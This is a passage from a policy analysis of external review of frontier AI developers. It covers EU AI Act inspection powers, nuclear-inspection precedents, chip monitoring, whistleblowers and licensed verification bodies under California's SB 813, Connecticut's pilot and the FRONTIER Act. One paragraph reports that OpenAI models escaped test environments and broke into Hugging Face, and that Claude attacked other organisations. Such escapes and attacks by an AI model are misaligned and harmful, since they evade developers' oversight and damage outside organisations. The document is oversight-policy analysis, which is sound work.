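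The argument weakens further if people doubt the reviewer. In the earlier example, where four systems in five were safe, a developer that knew its system was safe could expect a published review to raise public confidence from 80% to about 93% if everyone knew the reviewer was good, but only to 85% if the reviewer had an even chance of being good. If a review is worthwhile to the developer only when it raises confidence by more than ten points, the developer will accept the good reviewer and reject the doubtful one. The public could not then tell whether a developer refused because its system was dangerous or because it expected too little benefit from the review.

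All three problems affect frontier AI. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment are weak evidence that it had something to hide about safety, because fear of helping competitors is a credible reason for them. No proof exists for the most serious claims, because nobody has a settled way to measure them.

People can draw firmer conclusions from a developer's refusal when the request is easy to grant. A developer can easily name its outside evaluators, state how long they had, or confirm that the version they tested is the one on sale. It could also let a reviewer confirm that safety work receives more than an agreed share of its computing power, without publishing the exact share. If it declined, the public would have better grounds for suspicion than if it refused to publish its training methods.

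The same reasoning gives voluntary access some force. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about the authority, but after a public promise of continuing access, expelling the evaluators would be conspicuous and hard to explain innocently. Narrowing their work would attract much less attention, so METR's freedom to report such changes matters.

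### The European Commission's powers

A law can fine developers who refuse inspection. In the example with an inspection cost of 15 points, a fine worth 10 points would mean that only developers below 10 refused, instead of all those below 30. A fine that matched or exceeded the inspection cost would leave no reason to refuse. That cost may be very large for a company with valuable secrets, and the fine would then have to be just as large.

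Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

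The Commission first made major use of the powers after the summer's escapes from test environments, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked other organisations. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

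The Act may not cover what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing its scope. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

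The wording of the Act partly supports each side. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real organisations. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, which is a poor description of a model escaping from a simulation by accident. The Commission has a better argument in another article, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. It applies most clearly to a model that the company sells in Europe, whether it does so before or after the incident.

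A model that is never sold is harder for the Commission to inspect. The Act's preamble suggests exempting models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether writing code for a future product is "essential" to it. If the exemption covers such work, the Commission could inspect a chatbot on sale in Europe but have no right to examine the stronger model that helped to build it.

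The articles on general-purpose models also do not provide for surprise visits, which the Commission can make in competition cases. The Commission has to specify what it wants, and the company then prepares the answer. Fines for misleading replies discourage lying, but officials can ask for a document only if they have some idea that it exists. Embedded evaluators could tell officials what to ask for, if their agreements with developers allowed it.

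Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full November assessment and whatever else the company knows about accelerating research. A subpoena can bring existing evidence to people who do not depend on the company for access. It would be less useful for finding out whether a model was safe if nobody had run the necessary tests.

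### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

Courts cannot use fines to force a government to open a secret laboratory. The closest precedent for inspecting one is nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and review camera footage. They pay closest attention to enriched uranium and plutonium, because a nuclear bomb requires one or the other. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb.

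During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and found the declared material in order. At the same time, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors' favourable reports were accurate but covered only what Iraq had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open any site the inspectors asked to see. Using a defector's information and satellite photographs, they tracked down the enrichment equipment, although Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while trucks drove it away.

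In 1992 North Korea declared to the agency that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams. Chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium at least three times. The agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had established that the declaration was wrong but could not determine how much plutonium was missing. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

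Many governments later misread Iraq's refusal badly. Iraq obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s, and these governments concluded that it was still hiding banned weapons. In early 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain did not trust the IAEA and invaded anyway, and the American-led search that followed found that the programme had ended in 1991. According to the search team's final report, Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe that he might still have banned weapons, a motive for secrecy that the simple disclosure argument leaves out.

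### Chips and informants

For inspectors, computing hardware is the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to conceal. An inspectorate could register the chips when they leave the factory and later check that they are where their owners say. Hibbard suggested a cruder version of this, in which chips would not work in large clusters without a certificate.

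Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should also save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the record of each training run that the developer gave them. If a secret project used 10,000 of a country's one million registered chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But the sample would never reveal a project that used smuggled, unregistered chips. The inspectors, like those at Tuwaitha, would have an accurate account only of what the country had declared.

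Chips are also harder to control than plutonium in some respects. Most of them do ordinary work, so having them is not evidence of wrongdoing. A finished model leaves no chemical residue, and someone can copy it to another country in hours. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Monitoring hardware could therefore catch large projects at the frontier for some time, but would be much less effective against a country willing to stay a few years behind.

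Informants can reveal projects that are missing from every register, as the Iraqi defector did. AI companies have sometimes made it difficult for staff to speak out. In 2024 it emerged that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, though the threat alone could have kept people quiet. The company released former staff from the agreements.

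The law now gives some informants more protection. Since August 2026, EU rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, and the Commission's AI Office has a confidential channel for such reports. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Neither law would do much to protect an engineer on a secret military project, who could go to prison for speaking to a foreign inspector.

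An informant's report also needs checking, because a former employee may be mistaken or want revenge. It is most useful when inspectors have both something specific to look for and the right to search for it, as the 1991 inspectors did. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation may receive an equally specific tip and have no way to follow it up.

Informants are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported within the year, and one known to 20 has an 18% chance. As AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, fewer people will need to know about a secret project.

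## Licensed review bodies in current law and proposals

A government that wants outside review but has few AI experts can license private organisations to do it. Most American legislation on outside review now uses this approach. The bills differ mainly in how an organisation gets and loses its licence, and in what a developer gains by passing a review.

### Regulatory markets

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed what they called regulatory markets. A government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would write their own rules and tests and compete for customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose customers missed the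 targets. Weil reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has argued for a similar system of "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision.

This works best where the government can count the outcomes. If the target is a maximum number of crashes per million miles, officials can judge a regulator of self-driving cars without understanding its methods. They could not judge a regulator of frontier AI this way. Suppose one regulator's customers together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless rival's customers have a 5% chance. The first group has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the second has about a 60% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would tell the government very little about which regulator was better, so officials would still have to judge the regulators' methods.

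Fathom, the non-profit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, calls the private reviewers independent verification organisations (IVOs). In its version, unlike Clark and Hadfield's, developers would choose whether to take part, and would do so to earn a trusted certificate and some legal protection. Fathom describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. But in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, the government sets only broad goals, and the IVOs both write the technical criteria and test against them. A lenient IVO could therefore write easy criteria and report every test result accurately, and repeating its tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, would not reveal the leniency.

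### California's SB 813

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses an early version of California's SB 813, which would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. The state attorney general would have designated these bodies. Each designation would have lasted three years, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. In a later draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, a new state commission would have set a minimum standard and an advanced one.

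Legislators removed the immunity, the commission and both standards from the bill before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. Weil's statement that the bill failed is true only of the version with the liability shield.

Under the signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs and has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they employ people with enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the IVO may not depend on the company for its operations or management. The agency must also consider whether financial relationships could affect an IVO's judgement, but the law sets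 no limit on how much of an IVO's income can come from one client.

The agency can suspend or remove an IVO. The agency's procedures for doing so must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list does not include missing a dangerous flaw, although a serious enough miss would presumably cast doubt on the IVO's competence.

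Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and they gain little from passing its audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. The agency must set up a register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A team that tests whether a model can break into computer networks would probably not have to register, since it is not checking legal compliance.

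The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It complained that SB 813 contains few objective minimum qualifications for an IVO, and argued that legislators should first work out where independent verification is needed. The complaint about qualifications is fair. The law could have required applicants to find planted flaws, and the agency could still add such a test. Requiring degrees or certificates would not have helped much.

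### Connecticut and other states

Connecticut passed its omnibus AI act, SB 5, in the spring of 2026, before California passed its law. The act includes a four-year pilot, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, and companies that pass can display a seal of approval. Weil writes that certification would also help them in court without shielding them entirely.

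Even partial protection can make a developer less careful. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages and could halve that with a safeguard costing $30 million. It will buy the safeguard, which saves it $50 million. If a certificate halves whatever the courts award, the safeguard saves only $25 million, and the developer will skip it unless the IVO requires it. The state therefore needs IVOs strict enough to make up for the protection their certificates give.

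A short list of IVOs does not guarantee strict review, because a developer that can choose among them needs only one that is lenient. If half of all applicants are lenient and the department cannot tell which, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five it approves will be lenient.

Virginia has so far only asked a state commission to study the IVO model, under a law signed by Governor Abigail Spanberger, as Fathom noted when it welcomed Connecticut's pilot. The Illinois legislature's SB 315 instead requires independent audits of frontier developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference between the Illinois bill and the transparency laws of California and New York.

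### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of these designs is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill provides for two kinds of outside review.

The simpler kind applies to "large" developers, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Each year they would hire an auditor to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

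"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, internal governance and risk monitoring are good enough.

**Getting a licence.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and measures, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get a developer to correct faults, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Weil's objection that an agency needs expertise to judge private reviewers is especially strong here, because new IVOs will have no track records to check. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary, but the bill leaves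 their selection to later regulations.

The Under Secretary would also have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry as a whole. This is stricter than California's rule, which concerns only the company under assessment. It is also hard to reconcile with the market the bill would create, because only a handful of AI developers would have to hire an IVO. A strict reading might leave nobody eligible, and then the duty to hire an IVO would never take effect, because it starts up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client.

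The IVO would judge precautions acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. No reviewer can currently tell those probabilities apart. Under the bill, a private firm would also decide how much benefit justifies a risk to people who never agreed to it, which is a political question.

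The bill's best parts are its rules on access and reporting. The IVO could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and its work would cover models that a developer uses only internally. It would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad report. If new information overturned a favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that. Developers could redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could read the original and rule on whether a redaction was justified, whereas METR had nobody to appeal to when Anthropic removed most of its key evidence.

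An IVO could not stop a release itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days. A final order could then extend the suspension for renewable 90-day periods. Leaving the decision to the Secretary is sensible because an IVO's mistake could not lead to a suspension unless an official agreed with it.

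The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it failed to follow the plan in an important respect, if its methods became obsolete, or if it lost its independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to have adequate precautions, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had not carried it out.

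That exception gives IVOs a good reason to be frank, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations, in which a developer could overlook the important ones. Revoking an IVO's license may also be too severe a penalty to use. If only two or three IVOs exist, closing one could leave developers without a reviewer. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when they settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it. Arthur Andersen's collapse had already reduced the large accounting firms from five to four.

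**Liability.** If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO except for death or serious injury that resulted from its wilful misconduct. Without such protection, a small non-profit could hardly afford to take part. But an IVO that was merely careless would risk only its licence, whereas Weil's proposal would make insurers pay when they misjudge a developer. The bill offers developers no liability shield, but compliance would spare them fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. That would probably override Illinois's requirement, but California's SB 813 might survive because it requires nothing of developers.

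The 10^26 threshold could become a weakness because the Under Secretary can raise it but not lower it, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. This definition adjusts automatically as the technology advances, but it leaves more room for argument about who is covered.

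### Brundage and colleagues' levels of assurance

A licensed reviewer could base a certificate on two weeks of queries or on a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that would let readers tell the difference.

| Level | What the auditor needs | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks with one system and some non-public information | The system probably has the stated properties, if the company's own statements are true |
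| 2 | Months, more non-public information, and a view of the whole company | The company's claims are not the product of carelessness or selective testing, if it is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3 | Access across all relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions taken on trust | The company's safety claims hold up broadly, though a very determined deception might survive |
| 4 | Enough access and verification to detect deliberate concealment | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

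Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 still need research, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the leading developers begin with trial audits. Two rival countries that had agreed to limit their AI programmes would want something like Level 4, since each would expect the other to cheat.

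The levels are one of eight design principles. Another is that auditors should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They should examine the company as a whole, because they learn little about who can steal a model by testing it. Auditors should choose their own measures of success and be free to widen the audit when something unexpected turns up. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but not influence its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want deep but secure access, continuous monitoring, strict safeguards for independence, and standardised reports that state the level of assurance.

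The access rules in the FRONTIER Act would support an audit at roughly Level 2. So if a licensed IVO found a developer's precautions adequate, readers would still have to assume that the developer had not tried to deceive it. SB 813 does not require an IVO to state how much assurance its audit provides, so two developers could hold similar certificates from the same IVO after very different examinations. Requiring every certificate to state its assurance level would add almost no burden.

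Brundage and colleagues also propose tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialities. The FRONTIER Act has a single licence covering every kind of catastrophe, from a cyberattack to a biological weapon. An IVO could subcontract work it did not understand, but it would have to know enough to choose a good subcontractor and take responsibility for the result.

### Selection criteria in the European Union

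The European Union has no licensed reviewers of general-purpose AI. Its rules set criteria for two groups of outsiders, whom different people choose.

Under the AI Act, independent experts appointed by the European Commission to evaluate a model must meet the same criteria as members of its scientific panel: expertise in AI, independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. These criteria are broad, and the Commission has to decide how much expertise is enough. But because the developer has no part in choosing the experts, they do not lose a client if their findings disappoint it.

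Developers that sign the EU's code of practice choose their own external evaluators. For models that could pose systemic risks, the evaluators must know the relevant risk well and have experience testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

The code lets a developer skip external evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if the developer searched early enough but found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty. This exception is reasonable because experts are scarce, but a search can also fail because good evaluators refuse the terms offered, such as a veto over publication. To tell why a search failed, the Commission's AI Office would need to see those terms as well as the list of people the developer approached.

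### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of licensing mostly base their case on what governments cannot do. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses organisations to judge each developer's precautions instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. An IVO could replace an obsolete test in a week, while an agency might need a year to change a regulation.

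Supporters also expect competition to improve the tests. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop in Paris in February 2026, reports that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, whereas real failures may emerge only after hundreds of exchanges. On this view, IVOs competing to provide assurance would develop more realistic tests and start a "race to the top".

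That would happen if whoever chooses the IVO wanted a harder test. Under most of these designs the developer chooses, and it has a reason to pay for a harder test only if customers, insurers or courts can tell which certificates came from harder tests and value those more. Fathom acknowledges that the market has not yet formed at scale, industry demand is still weak and investors are hesitant. A law that made review compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers, would create demand for certificates but not necessarily for harder tests.

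Critics expect IVOs to compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. Licensing is supposed to prevent this by giving each IVO something to lose. Suppose an IVO expects $50 million in future profit, including $10 million from a client that will leave if it gets a bad report. If the IVO wrongly passes the client, it keeps the full $50 million unless someone finds out, in which case it loses its licence and all of that profit. Passing the client is therefore more profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. An inspector could make exposure that likely for routine promises, such as who may copy a model's weights. For a judgement about catastrophic risk, the chance of exposure may be close to zero for years.

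Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of decisions. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. But an IVO that arrives after a decision can examine only what staff recorded when they made it.

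Another fear is that developers will use a weak certificate to gain strong legal protection. That was a serious objection to SB 813 in 2025, when a pass would have brought immunity. It applies much less to the signed law or the FRONTIER Act, though Connecticut's pilot still deserves watching. Legislators evidently took the objection seriously, but removing the immunity also removed most of a developer's reason to volunteer. A state that wants voluntary review without a liability shield might do better to require a certificate from companies that sell AI to the government, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

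The largest developers may also come to control the system, most realistically by influencing the criteria. California's agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Competitors may expose one another's self-serving suggestions, but they will probably agree on anything that makes review easier for all of them. Publishing each participant's proposals would help outsiders notice this. The cost of review is unlikely to give the largest developers control. Three annual audits at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest level, would come to 0.18% of the $1 billion that a developer must spend on AI before the FRONTIER Act's audit rule applies to it.

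The companies that IVOs would review have been fairly welcoming. Fathom counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those converging on independent verification, and Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both California laws. Those laws place little burden on OpenAI, since neither forces a developer to hire anyone. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, which would burden it more. The FRONTIER Act is mandatory, but it uses computing power and money to determine which developers it covers.

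Legislators could reduce the risk of leniency without giving up private expertise. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If the Under Secretary did this at random and used a different IVO each time, it would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat, at least for repeatable findings. The regulations could also require developers to announce each IVO they engage or drop, and to give a reason, which would make reviewer shopping visible. Assigning IVOs to developers would be more effective still, but would require changing the bill, which lets developers choose, as do most of the designs in the table.

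| Design | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who can dismiss or disqualify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer can switch; government can withdraw the licence |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants a review | Developer, at market rates | Developer; state agency can end the designation |
| Connecticut's pilot | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Developer | Developer can go elsewhere; state department controls approval |
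| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer; no licence needed | Developer | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer; Under Secretary can revoke the licence |
| Brundage and colleagues | Developer, on standard terms meant to prevent shopping | Usually the developer, until someone finds a better model | An "auditor of auditors" can withdraw accreditation |
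| EU code of practice | Developer, within set criteria | Developer, or the evaluator's own funders | Developer |
| EU AI Act, appointed experts | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |
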